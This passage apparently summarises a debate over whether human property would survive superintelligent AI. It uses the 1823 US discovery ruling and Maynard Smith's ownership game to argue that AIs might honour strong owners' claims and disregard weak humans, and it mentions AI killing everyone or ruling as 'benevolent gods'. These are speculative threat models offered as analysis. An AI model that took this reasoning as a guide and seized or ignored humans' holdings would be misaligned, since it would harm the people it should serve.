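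American law provides an uncomfortable precedent. In 1823 the Supreme Court held that a European power that "discovered" land in America gained a title that other European powers had to respect. The Native people living there could stay for the time being, but they could sell only to the government that claimed the land. The strong powers had a workable property system among themselves, and they built it partly to decide which of them could take land from the weak.

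The best reply comes from biology. In the 1970s, John Maynard Smith used game theory to explain why animals often yield a territory to whichever of them reached it first. Suppose a territory is worth 10 to two equally strong animals, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that sets it back 16. An animal that fights only for territory it already holds gets 10 as the owner and nothing as the intruder, an average of 5. One that always fights gets 10 as the owner but loses 3 on average as the intruder, for an overall average of 3.5. Respecting ownership is therefore the better strategy, even though nobody enforces it.

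The rule works because a fight between equals does so much damage. If an intruder has a nine in ten chance of winning a prize worth 10, and otherwise suffers an injury worth only 1, attacking brings it 8.9 on average. AIs might therefore respect the claims of strong owners and ignore those of weak ones, as the European powers did. Humans would be safe only if breaking the rule against them made AIs trust each other less. That could happen if AIs differed greatly in strength, because the weaker ones would have good reason to worry about what happened to humans. It seems less likely if a single AI had no equals.

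People who expect property to survive usually imagine a different kind of AI, one successfully trained to follow the law and serve its users. Money and property might then last simply because they benefit the people in power and are hard to abolish. *On owning galaxies* replies that even an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived.

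The second objection is much less frightening than the first. According to *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, AI might make normal property relations meaningless, either because it kills everyone or because superintelligent AIs rule like "benevolent gods" and even out differences in wealth. If benevolent AIs ruled, humans would lose their titles to the galaxies but might not need them.
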